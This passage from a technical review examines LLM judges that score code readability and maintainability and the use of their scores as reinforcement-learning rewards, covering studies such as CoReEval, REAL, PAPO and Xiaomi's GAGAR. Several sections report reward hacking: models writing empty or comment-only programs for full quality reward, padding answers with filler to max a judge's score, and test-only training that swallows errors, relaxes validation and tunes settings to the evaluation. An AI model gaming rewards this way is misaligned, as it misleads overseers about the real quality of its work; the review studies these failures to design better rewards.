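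Agreement among human raters is a more useful comparison. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) notes that in earlier studies individual raters correlated at about 0.5 with the average rating, and it found similarly imperfect agreement when developers rated 120 Java methods written by a model. On Java, the correlation for the CoReEval judges was about half of that 0.5.

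The sample may partly explain the Python result. People rated only 2% of the Python code as unreadable, and when most programs get similar ratings, even a good judge will have a low correlation with them. That can't explain the CUDA result, because people's ratings of the CUDA code varied widely.

The correlations also combine all ten judges, so the best of them may have done better. But the individual models' errors don't suggest that one was far ahead. On a five-point scale, Mistral Large had the smallest average error, 0.56 points. GPT-4o's was 0.71, about the same as the 0.72 of Phi-3 Mini, a model with 4.2 billion parameters.

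The researchers then gave the judges six criteria that developers had valued in earlier research, including structure, nesting and a clear goal. The judges' explanations changed a lot. For Python, the share that mentioned nesting rose from 5% to 81%. The scores came no closer to people's ratings overall, with an average error of 0.98 before and 1.00 after, although the error on Java test code fell from 0.88 to 0.84. A judge can therefore cite the right criteria and still give the wrong score, so reading a few of its explanations is not an adequate check.

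### Strong agreement in Kadam's study

Kadam found much stronger agreement in October 2026, when validating a judge for a comparison of training methods and other techniques. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, scored programs from 1 to 5 for readability and maintainability, with a correction for length. Kadam rated 440 of the programs, 110 from each of four models, on a scale with written descriptions of what the grades mean. An engineer who was not an author of the study rated 383 of the same programs without seeing Kadam's ratings or any automated score.

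| Comparison | Weighted kappa | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 and the author | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Opus 5.5 and the mean of the two raters | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| The author and the second rater | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Opus 5.5 and a second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| The analyzer's issue count and the author | – | −0.81 |

The judge agreed with the author more than the second rater did, so by this measure it is as good as another developer. The second row is less encouraging, because the judge agreed less with the average of the two raters than with the author alone. Averaging usually cancels some of the raters' individual errors and raises their agreement with a third. The drop suggests that the second rater agreed with the judge much less than the author did.

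A rough calculation supports this. If we treat the Spearman figures as Pearson correlations and assume that both raters spread their scores equally widely, the second rater's correlation with the judge is about 0.52. That is respectable, and close to the 0.55 agreement between Buse and Weimer's students and their group average. The second rater's scores are the fairest test of the judge in this study, because that rater worked blind and did not design the scale.

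The last row of the table shows that the author's ratings followed the analyzer's count of maintainability issues slightly more closely than they followed the judge's scores. (The correlation is negative because more issues went with lower ratings.) If counting issues predicts the ratings that well, the sample probably contains many large differences in quality, which are easiest for any judge to rank. None of these figures measures how often the judge picks the better of two similar answers to one task.

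### What could explain the gap

The newer judges are probably part of the explanation. Opus 5.5 is far more capable than any model in CoReEval, and GPT-6.1 Sol, from a different company, also correlated with the human ratings at 0.74. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, described below, gives a result in between. On pairs that differed in readability, the correlation with expert preferences was 0.32 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, and 0.02 for Qwen3-Coder-30B.

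Giving raters written descriptions of the grades may matter as much. Kadam's raters followed such descriptions, and the judges used a rubric for the same qualities. The people who rated the CoReEval code followed their own ideas of readability, which the judges were not given. Giving better instructions to the judge alone doesn't seem to be enough. The six criteria in CoReEval made little difference, and *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric made judges agree more with each other but not with people. Those judges scored summaries, conversations and medical answers, but the same probably holds for code, so judges that agree with each other still need to be checked against developers.

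Length control may also have increased the judge's agreement with the raters by removing a preference for long answers that they did not share. Comparing agreement with and without the correction would show how much it helped.

The choice of raters may also have raised the agreement. One of the two raters was the author, who works at Cerby. If the second came from the same company, shared habits would have raised their agreement further. Researchers who rate with their own scheme can agree well even with an older judge. In *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026), two of the authors rated 100 code review comments, and their kappa with Llama-3.1-70B was 0.64 for clarity and 0.85 for relevance.

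The two studies differ in all of these respects, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. A direct test would have Opus 5.5 score the CoReEval code and GPT-4o score the 440 programs. If Opus did well on both sets and GPT-4o on neither, the judge would be the main reason the results differ.

### When competent developers disagree

*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (May 2026) measured how much developers' tastes differ. In the study, 73 experts compared 2,944 pairs of Python solutions. The two solutions in each pair differed in amount of commenting, modularity (how far the code is split into functions), readability or efficiency. Three experts rated each pair on a scale from 0 (strong preference for the first solution) to 5 (strong preference for the second).

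| What differed between the solutions | Average difference between two experts' answers |
|---|---|
| Comments | 1.93 |
| Modularity | 1.81 |
| Efficiency | 1.67 |
| Readability | 1.49 |

The experts' ratings of comments differed by about as much as whole numbers picked at random from 0 to 5, which differ by 1.94 on average. The experts agreed more on readability, but the researchers had used a formula to select pairs in which one solution was both more readable and less complex. The experts would probably have agreed less on pairs in which the more readable solution was also more complex.

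One pair was two versions of a function that generates Fibonacci numbers, one with few comments and one with a comment on nearly every step. Two experts answered 1, preferring few comments, and the third answered 5. A majority vote would label the version with few comments as better, and DPO would give that label the same weight as a unanimous one.

The Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement among developers. If two-thirds of them prefer one version, its score should be higher by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. If they are evenly split, the scores should be equal. But a single label records only one preference, so the reward model can only estimate the split from many similar pairs. What it learns then depends on whose preferences are more common in the data, as with commits from projects with opposite conventions.

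A dataset that keeps every developer's rating shows how divided they were, and stating the project's convention in the task can explain some of the disagreement. Predicting an individual developer's taste is harder. Vitale and colleagues (2025) tried it in *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* by showing a language model a few of a developer's earlier ratings. According to Ouédraogo and colleagues' summary, the model did worse than older methods that ignore individual differences, and 20% to 30% of the ratings were inconsistent even for the same developer. Some disagreement is therefore error rather than taste, and asking developers to rate a few programs twice would show how much.

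The models were inconsistent in a different way, because the code they chose often didn't match the description they chose. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* asked 13 models to choose between two descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", and then between two pieces of code that fitted them. The choices matched in only 25% of cases for GPT-5 mini, 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 35% for Gemini 3 Flash. Guessing would give 50%, so these three models tended to choose the code whose description they had just rejected. A judge's stated preferences are therefore a poor predictor of its scores.

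### Edits that should change the score and edits that should not

A team can also test a judge without any ratings, by editing a program in a way that has a known effect. The simplest test is to swap the order of two answers, which should not change the verdict. In the same study, GPT-5 mini chose the same solution in both orders in 63% of cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 55% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Qwen3-8B never did, because it always chose the same position, which is also the only reason its descriptions and code had matched 90% of the time. A team that collects preference pairs should have the judge compare each pair in both orders and discard the pairs on which its verdict changes.

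Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested edits to the code itself. They took 200 programming tasks in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution per task, and asked six models whether each solution was correct. Then they made changes that didn't affect what the code does:

- A comment reading "correct code" reduced the share of incorrect Python programs that GPT-4o recognized from 63% to 51%.
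- A comment that misdescribed the task reduced the share of correct Java programs that GPT-4o accepted from 87% to 60%.
- Replacing variable names with 24 random letters made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more lenient. It accepted more of the correct Python programs (73%, up from 64%) but recognized fewer of the incorrect ones (69%, down from 81%).
- An unused function at the top of the file reduced the share of correct Python programs that GPT-4o accepted from 85% to 78%.

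Asking the judges to write test cases first did not remove the problem.

These verdicts concern correctness, so they don't show that readability judges have the same faults. For a readability judge, some of the same edits should change the score:

| Edit | Correctness verdict should | Readability score should |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of two answers | stay the same | stay the same |
| Add a comment that praises the code | stay the same | not rise |
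| Replace clear names with random letters | stay the same | fall |
| Add a function that nothing calls | stay the same | fall |
| Add a comment that misdescribes the code | stay the same | fall |
| Add a comment that explains a difficult step | stay the same | rise |

A team needs both kinds of edit, because a judge that ignored every change would pass the tests for bias but would be useless for scoring readability. *Back to the Future* (2026) compares readability models on 1,100 pieces of code that people have rated, and also checks whether the models' scores fall when the researchers deliberately make code harder to read.

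The change in score also has to be larger than the judge's normal variation. In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025), four of nine models gave varying scores to unchanged code, with standard deviations of up to 4.8 points, or about 7% of the average score. A three-point change in such a judge's score after an edit may therefore be normal variation.

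Length is harder to test because it can be a fault or a side effect of clearer code. Judges seem to overvalue it. Kadam's review cites research in which judges preferred longer explanations of code while developers preferred shorter ones. But a useful docstring also makes a function longer, so correcting for length can remove real improvements along with the bias. A fairer test would compare two versions of equal length, one with a useful docstring and one with an uninformative docstring such as "This function does what its name suggests".

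### Training the judge on developers' critiques

If a judge often disagrees with developers, a team can train it on the developers' feedback. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this for a system that reviews its engineers' code. One model lists possible problems in a code change, such as duplicated logic, and a judge scores each problem from 0 to 10. Both are based on Llama 3.1 70B. The system drops problems with low scores.

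To train the judge, Meta showed an early version of the reviews to a group of developers, who gave each reported problem a thumbs up or down and wrote a short critique. Developers were more willing to do this than to compare two whole reviews. Their feedback covered about 1,500 changes. Another Llama model filtered out the poor critiques and rewrote the rest, and Meta used these for supervised fine-tuning of the judge.

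The judge correctly predicted developers' verdicts on 62% of 200 reviews, half with a thumbs up and half with a thumbs down. The original Llama model got 56% right, and guessing would get 50%. The judge got 12 more reviews right than the original model, a gain that could partly be luck. It is still a weak substitute for a developer because it is wrong about 38% of reviews.

The judge and a set of hand-written filters raised the full system's precision, the share of reported problems that engineers had also confirmed, from 13% to 78%. They also lowered the share of confirmed problems that the system found, from 9% to 1.2%. The test set had about 80 changes with two to four confirmed problems each, so the 78% is based on only a handful of correct reports per run. Wong and colleagues chose this trade-off because developers mind false alarms more than missed problems. After the release, about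 60% of the engineers who clicked a thumbs up or down gave a thumbs up.

Meta also used the judge to make 8,400 preference pairs for training the reviewer with DPO. Each pair consisted of two reported problems, and the system produces code reviews rather than code. The results show whether developers found the reviews useful. Wong and colleagues leave measuring whether the code improved to later work.

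## Using a rubric score as a reward in reinforcement learning

A judge's scores may match developers' opinions of existing code and still make a poor reward. Reinforcement learning makes any high-scoring answer more common, and over many thousands of attempts a model is likely to produce some that score well for the wrong reason.

### When quality is the only reward

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early failure of this kind. The paper introduces REAL, a method that rewards a coding model for writing code without detectable faults. In the first runs, on a security dataset called PurpleLLaMA, the reward depended only on whether an analyzer found a fault. The model learned to write empty programs or programs containing only comments, which earned the full reward because they had no faults to find.

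They later tried a quality-only reward on ordinary programming problems, and the drop in correctness depended on the model's size. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, fell from solving 19.7% of the problems to 4.4%, while 99.8% of its programs passed the quality check. The 7-billion-parameter model lost only 2.5 percentage points, from 59.0% to 56.5%. The larger model could probably write correct programs that also passed the check, so writing incorrect ones would have raised its reward less.

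Kadam's review cites similar cases. In one study, effectively empty output had a perfect maintainability index and no code smells. In another, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that passed the analyzer CodeQL.

A quality-only reward doesn't always have this result. *Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used Pylint's overall score as the only reward for DiffuCoder, a diffusion model that refines a whole program repeatedly instead of writing it one token at a time. DiffuCoder then solved 67.1% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 53.9% when it was trained on test results. But Pylint's quality criteria probably explain little of this gain, because the model reached 65.2% when it was rewarded for any output that contained extractable code. The test reward was near zero for most attempts, so the model had little to learn from it. These figures measure correctness,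 so they don't show whether the code became cleaner.

A judge would probably give an empty program a low score, but it can overrate long answers. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with a judge's score as the only reward. The judge compared each solution with a reference and graded it 0, 0.5 or 1. Accuracy on the competition problems in OlympiadBench rose to 44.0% in the first 300 training steps. Then the solutions grew much longer, because long solutions scored higher, and accuracy stopped improving. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the judge's scores reached the maximum. By the end, the model was writing memorized filler unrelated to the question.

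This judge's grade matched the majority grade of three annotators on 91.2% of 500 solutions that the model wrote before training. But those solutions didn't contain the padding that the model later learned to write, so the comparison did not test how the judge would grade it. A team that uses a judge as a reward should therefore repeat the comparison with developers during training, using the model's latest code.

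In code, the easiest padding is comments, which a prompt like CodeUltraFeedback's already rewards. The tests offer no protection, because comments don't affect them.

### REAL's combined reward

To stop the model from writing empty programs, Yao and colleagues added a reward for passing tests:

$$r=\alpha\,r_{\text{quality}}+(1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{tests}}$$

$r_{\text{quality}}$ is 1 if the analyzer finds no fault and 0 otherwise. $r_{\text{tests}}$ is the share of tests that the program passes. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. REAL averages the two rewards, so its $\alpha$ is 0.5. A program that doesn't run gets a reward of −1.

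For maintainability, the team trained Qwen2.5-Coder on 2,038 problems from APPS and tested it on 519 others. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Solved (%) | No fault found (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0 | 15.8 | 10.8 |
| None, but the prompt asks for maintainable code | 56.5 | 23.1 | 16.0 |
| SFT on maintainable solutions | 52.6 | 86.9 | 46.6 |
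| Reward for tests only | 66.7 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| Reward for quality only | 56.5 | 94.4 | 54.1 |
| REAL's combined reward | 66.7 | 92.3 | 62.0 |

The model trained on the combined reward solved as many problems as the one trained on the test reward alone, so quality improved without reducing correctness. The two aims hardly conflict here because the analyzer is MyPy, a type checker that reports missing type hints and operations that don't suit the declared types. In one of the paper's examples, a function declares a temperature as text and then multiplies it by 9/5.

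Type hints are useful to whoever maintains the code, but they are a small part of maintainability and an even smaller part of readability. The clear invoice function has none, so it would fail REAL's check. The tangled one would pass if its first line became

```python
def overdue_total(a: list[dict[str, Any]], t: date) -> float:
```

and the rest stayed as it was, with the double negative and the branches that do nothing. A reward based on this check would favor the tangled function. The rise from 15.8% to 92.3% therefore shows that the model learned to declare types consistently. It can't show more than that, because the same detector supplied the reward and marked the test.

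A test-only reward can also affect qualities it doesn't measure. Some tasks in REAL's security experiments required a database query, and the analyzer checked the programs for SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands. On these tasks, training the 7-billion-parameter model on tests alone reduced the share of its programs with no detected flaws from 88.2% to 5.9%. If a shortcut helps the model pass the tests and the reward doesn't penalize it, training will make the shortcut more common.

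### Joining quality to tests

Several formulas can combine the two signals, and they differ most in how they treat tidy code that fails. For example, a model might make four attempts at the invoice task. The first is the clear function, and the second is the tangled one. The third is the clear function with `<=` in place of `<`, so it wrongly counts invoices due today. The fourth is a good docstring followed by `return 0`, which passes three of the task's four tests because the right answer in those three is 0.

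| Attempt | Tests passed | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear function | 4 of 4 | 0.9 |
| Tangled function | 4 of 4 | 0.5 |
| Clear function with `<=` | 3 of 4 | 0.9 |
| `return 0` | 3 of 4 | 1.0 |

The quality scores are illustrative, and the last one is high because there is so little code to find fault with. The next table shows the advantage each attempt would get from GRPO, which compares rewards within the group. (REAL uses an older algorithm, PPO, which computes advantages differently, but the rewards would have the same order.)

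| Way of joining quality to tests | Clear | Tangled | Clear with `<=` | `return 0` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only, all or nothing | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Add the two scores, with equal weights | +1.37 | −1.37 | −0.34 | +0.34 |
| Add them, but give quality credit only to passing code | +1.36 | +0.55 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| Multiply quality by an all-or-nothing test result | +1.46 | +0.40 | −0.93 | −0.93 |
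| Add a separate quality advantage among passing attempts | +2.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Redistribute credit among passing attempts | +1.29 | +0.71 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Plain addition gives the worst result. It makes `return 0` more likely and discourages the tangled function, although the tangled function is correct. In general, a failing program beats a passing one under addition when

$$\alpha\,(q_{\text{fail}}-q_{\text{pass}})>(1-\alpha)\,(t_{\text{pass}}-t_{\text{fail}})$$

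where $q$ is the quality score and $t$ is the test reward. Here the failing program leads by 0.5 on quality and trails by 0.25 on tests, so it wins whenever $\alpha$ is above one third. With an all-or-nothing test reward it would trail by 1, and $\alpha$ would have to exceed two thirds. If quality then gets no more than half of the weight, failing code can at best tie with passing code. So REAL's formula is riskier with partial credit for tests, particularly when many of the tests are easy to pass.

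The other formulas give quality credit only to code that passes the tests. In their survey, Masud and colleagues treat preference rewards as suitable for secondary goals and advise making them conditional on correct execution where possible. Kadam used a stricter rule to train two Gemma models, rewarding only code that passed the tests and had no analyzer findings.

Conditional credit prevents failing code from winning, but a model can still game the judge with working code. Adding a comment to every line could raise the clear function from 0.9 to 1.0 under any of these formulas.

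### A separate advantage for quality

The fifth row of the table follows Tan and colleagues. They compute the usual advantage from test results (in their case, from whether the final answer is right) and add a second one that compares only the passing attempts with each other:

$$A_i=A_i^{\text{tests}}+\frac{q_i-\operatorname{mean}(q_{\text{passing}})}{\operatorname{std}(q_{\text{passing}})}$$

Only passing attempts get the second term, and it is zero if fewer than two pass. In the example, the two passing functions have an average quality of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so the clear one gains 1 and the tangled one loses 1. That loss cancels the credit the tangled function got for being correct.

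Like GRPO's formula, the second term magnifies small differences in score. Scores of 0.90 and 0.89 would also lead to final advantages of +2 and 0. Tan and colleagues' judge used only three grades, so most near-ties became exact ties, which get no correction. A team that adopts the method for readability would benefit from keeping the grades coarse.

On OlympiadBench, Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.3% with this method, 46.3% when the reward was correctness alone, and 46.7% when the two scores were multiplied. When every attempt in a group is correct, summing and multiplying give identical advantages, because multiplying by 1 changes nothing and the correctness term of the sum is zero. Tan and colleagues nevertheless attribute the multiplied reward's lower score partly to these groups, where they say it leaves almost no signal. Any real difference between the two methods must start in groups where some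 attempts fail. There the multiplied reward mostly separates right from wrong, while the sum gives quality as much influence as correctness.

The team also replaced the judge's grades with random ones, and training on these did worse than training with no quality signal. Rewarding longer solutions among the correct ones raised accuracy to 47.0% before it fell to 40.5%. The judge's grades therefore contained useful information beyond length, although solutions still grew to about 4,600 tokens over the run.

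All of this training was on mathematics. The same model's score on HumanEval rose from 61.6% to 63.9%, but HumanEval only tests whether code works. For code quality, the study provides a formula and a warning about judges, but no evidence of improvement.

### Multiplying in MiMo-V2.6

Xiaomi uses two of these formulas to train its MiMo-V2.6 models, which work as coding agents on whole repositories. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the company's technical report, some of the tasks that the models usually solve have a multiplied reward:

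$$R_i=T_i\times S_i^{\text{solution}}\times S_i^{\text{behavior}}$$

$T_i$ is 1 if the patch passes the tests and 0 otherwise. The solution score measures the patch, including whether it handles unusual inputs and fits the surrounding code. The behavior score measures how the agent worked, for example whether it gathered evidence and checked the effects of its changes.

Both scores come from rubrics written for each task. An agent studies several earlier attempts alongside the task description and the repository, then writes criteria that separate good work from bad. To avoid over-specification, it isn't supposed to require other attempts to make the same choices as one successful attempt. During training, a judge enters the environment of each new attempt and scores it against these fixed criteria.

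Multiplication suits tasks that a model usually solves because it still works when every attempt passes.

The behavior score can also outweigh the quality of the code. If an agent writes an excellent patch (0.9) after careless work (0.5), the reward is 0.45. A mediocre patch (0.6) after careful work (0.9) gets 0.54, so training favors the worse patch. A team interested only in readability would have to leave out the behavior score or keep its range narrow.

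### GAGAR: ranking the passing patches

For its other coding tasks, Xiaomi mainly redistributes credit among passing attempts. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains the method, called GAGAR. A model makes 16 attempts at each task, and training keeps only the tasks on which some attempts pass and others fail. Like DAPO, GAGAR therefore discards the tasks on which every attempt passes, although those are the most useful for readability.

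An agentic judge then gets all the attempts at once, with the repository, the test results and a full record of what each agent did. It starts from a summary of the attempts, reads the parts that need a closer look, and can run its own checks. Any criticism must cite a place in the patch, an event in the record or a test result. The first version used Claude Opus 5 as the judge and took about 2,000 seconds per group of attempts. The team replaced Opus with an earlier checkpoint of MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which takes about 600 seconds.

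The judge first looks for passing attempts that copied a published fix and resets their reward to zero. It scores the remaining passing patches from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Examples of what lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable approach | 0.30 | Working around a symptom instead of fixing its cause |
| Precise implementation | 0.25 | Scattered special cases, redundant fallbacks |
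| Minimal changes | 0.20 | Unrelated refactoring, unnecessary helpers or branches |
| No unintended side effects | 0.15 | Changes to unrelated behavior, new risks in core code |
| Consistency with the codebase | 0.10 | One-off mechanisms, inconsistent style or comments |

Most of this concerns maintainability and the scope of the change. Style and comments appear only under the lowest-weighted criterion, and none of the criteria directly measures whether a developer can understand the code. The rule against unnecessary branches comes closest, and it would count against the tangled invoice function.

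The scores place each patch in one of three tiers. A patch is in the top tier if it scores at least 4 on every criterion and has no unresolved regression or serious fault in the process. It is in the bottom tier if, for instance, it has the lowest score for its approach, contains a workaround aimed at a specific test, or scores 2 or less on both minimal changes and side effects. All other patches are in the middle tier.

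Patches rank by tier first. Within a tier, they rank by weighted score, but the judge can revise that order if it gives evidence. A low score for style can therefore matter more than its weight suggests. For example, a patch with scores of 5, 5, 4, 4 and 3 has a weighted score of 4.45, but the 3 for consistency keeps it in the middle tier, below a patch that scores 4 on everything and has a weighted score of 4.0.

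Each patch gets a quality factor based on its rank. The best patch in the top tier gets 1 and the others in that tier get 0.9. Factors in the middle tier run from 0.85 down to 0.4, and every patch in the bottom tier gets 0.2.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25, and GAGAR subtracts it from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Every passing attempt starts with an advantage of 0.75 and every failing one with −0.25. If two of the passing patches are in the top tier, one is in the middle and one is at the bottom, the calculation goes like this:

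| Passing patch | Quality factor | Starting advantage | After the factor | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier, first | 1 | 0.75 | 0.750 | 1.02 |
| Top tier, second | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.92 |
| Middle tier | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.638 | 0.86 |
| Bottom tier | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.150 | 0.20 |
| **Sum** | 2.95 | 3.0 | 2.213 | 3.0 |

The factors alone would reduce the total advantage of the four passing patches from 3.0 to 2.213, while the advantages of the twelve failing attempts would still add up to −3.0. To restore the balance, GAGAR multiplies the four reduced advantages by 3.0/2.213, or about 1.36. The best patch now has five times the advantage of the worst, but all four advantages remain positive, so the model still learns that passing is better than failing.

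The rescaling only compares patches with each other. Without a cap, if all four were in the bottom tier, each would get back its full 0.75, as though they were all excellent. The team caps the multiplier at 1.5 and then subtracts the group's new average, so each would end up with about 0.36. A group of uniformly poor patches therefore has less influence on the model, which seems right for a quality reward.

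### What Xiaomi measured

Dong and colleagues compared GAGAR with test-only rewards when training MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a 310-billion-parameter model. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-development tasks, the GAGAR model passed 62.2% of tasks after 28 training steps, compared with 50.2% for the model trained on tests alone.

The gap is so large partly because the second run's results were getting worse. They peaked at 58.5% at step 20, then fell so quickly that the team stopped the run at step 28. Its attempts had grown longer, and more of them hit the length limit before the agent finished. The GAGAR run's best result was 63.4%, about 5 points above the second run's peak, but it came at step 44, after more training.

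The pass rates are evidence that GAGAR kept training stable, and the rescaling seems to have contributed a lot. In a third run, the team applied the quality factors without rescaling to restore the lost credit. The average attempt grew from 47,100 to 114,100 tokens in 30 steps, compared with 46,500 to 69,900 under the full method. The third run's DeepSWE pass rate was 56.2% at step 28. A run with a simple penalty for long attempts and no judge would have shown how much of the stability depended on judging quality. *MiMo-V2.6* describes such a penalty as a separate part of Xiaomi's training and credits it with curbing the growth in length.

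To measure quality itself, the team took up to three attempts from each model at each of 30 DeepSWE tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored and ranked the attempts without knowing which model had made them.

| At the last checkpoint the two runs shared | Tests only | GAGAR |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality score, out of 5 | 3.70 | 4.03 |
| Average win rate among passing patches (%) | 30.2 | 69.8 |
| Tasks on which the model had the top-ranked attempt (%) | 35.0 | 65.0 |

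The win rate is the most useful figure because it leaves out failing patches. The average score seems to include them, so the higher pass rate probably accounts for part of the gain. If failing patches scored one point lower than passing ones, a difference of 12 percentage points in pass rates would produce 0.12 of the 0.33-point gain. The last row is also uncertain because it covers only 30 tasks. The margin of error is roughly 17 percentage points either way, so 65% is barely distinguishable from an even split.

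A more basic problem with all three measures is that Opus 5 used the same five criteria as the judge that had supplied the reward. Using a different judge model reduces the risk that MiMo learned only to exploit one judge's quirks, but it doesn't show that the criteria match what developers want, and the comparison included no developer ratings. If all judges undervalue clear names, for example, neither the reward nor the evaluation would reveal the fault. The team had also used Opus 5 as the judge in the first version of GAGAR, so it was not new to the project.

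The timing of the comparison also favors GAGAR, because the test-only model had already deteriorated by the last checkpoint the two share. The test-only model's patches from step 20 might have compared better. Opus 5 also read the record of each agent's work, and the test-only model's records were longer and probably messier by the last shared checkpoint. That could have influenced the scores even where the final patches were equally good.

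A fairer test would use the best checkpoint from each run and show only the passing patches to developers who maintain the projects. The developers would pick the patch they would rather merge, without seeing the rubric or knowing how the agent had worked.

*MiMo-V2.6* gives qualitative evidence of how the code changed, based on separate audits from a maintainer's point of view. Models trained without the judge increasingly added code for compatibility problems that might never occur, caught errors and ignored them, relaxed validation, and changed settings to suit the evaluation. Models trained with the judge tended to write smaller patches that did only what the task required. The report gives no figures for these audits, so it is unclear how common each behavior was.

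Still, the list is plausible, because each habit can make a patch slightly more likely to pass its tests. An extra fallback might correct a wrong answer, and catching an error might keep a program from crashing. The list also fits the results of REAL's security experiments, where training on tests alone made a quality the reward didn't measure much worse. If this happens in most test-only training, a quality reward may be worth using even if it only prevents the decline.

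Using a judge adds to the cost of training. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on the reinforcement learning of MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the larger model, and grading accounted for 12.7% of that, or about $330,000. This figure covers all the tasks in the run, including some unrelated to code. The final models have no counterpart trained without grading, so their benchmark scores don't show what effect the grading had.

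### A rubric for the agent's behavior

A rubric reward for a coding agent may measure little about the agent's code. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric-based reward model developed at ByteDance with four equally weighted criteria: whether the agent follows a recommended workflow, whether its next action will produce useful information, whether it plans from what it already knows, and whether it avoids errors and loops. These criteria score the agent's behavior, not the names, structure or style of the code it writes.

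Huang and colleagues also used the scores differently from Xiaomi: they used them to select training examples, not as a reward in reinforcement learning, which they leave to later work. At each step, the agent proposed several possible actions and carried out the one the reward model scored highest. If the finished patch passed its tests, the whole attempt went into a set of 500 examples for fine-tuning.

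ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B solved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks before fine-tuning, 36.6% after fine-tuning on attempts selected by tests alone, and 42.6% when the reward model had also chosen among five actions at each step. In the last case, the agent made fewer avoidable errors, such as opening files that don't exist, and averaged 32.0 steps per task instead of 35.2.

Part of the gain may come from the correct patch, which the reward model was given along with the rubric. The reward model could score actions higher for leading toward the right file, even when the agent had no information pointing there. A comparison with a reward model given the patch but not the rubric would separate the two effects.

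The study did not measure the quality of the resulting code. An agent that follows a tidy process could write a more focused patch, but it can also reproduce a bug, run the tests, avoid every error and still fix the bug with an unreadable function. The study is therefore evidence only about solving more tasks with less wasted effort.

### What other companies say about their training

Xiaomi is unusual in publishing the criteria, the formula and a comparison with training on tests alone. In a shorter statement about its coding model, Lumen Outpost, Cosine says that its latest round of reinforcement learning directly optimized how the model writes code and fits it into an existing system, as well as whether the code works. The aim was to reduce "slop", by which Cosine means duplication, growing complexity and other low-quality changes that pass local tests.

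The company reports a gain of 5.6 percentage points on a benchmark called Slop-Bench, a relative gain of about 28%, which implies a rise from roughly 20% to 26%. The significance of this gain depends on whether Slop-Bench measures anything beyond the criteria in the reward. If the two use the same criteria, the figure has the same weakness as Xiaomi's quality scores.

A published quality rubric does not by itself indicate that a company trains on one. Cognition presents FrontierCode, whose rubrics Lu and colleagues describe, as a benchmark. Determining whether similar criteria have improved Cognition's own models would require comparing models trained with and without them.
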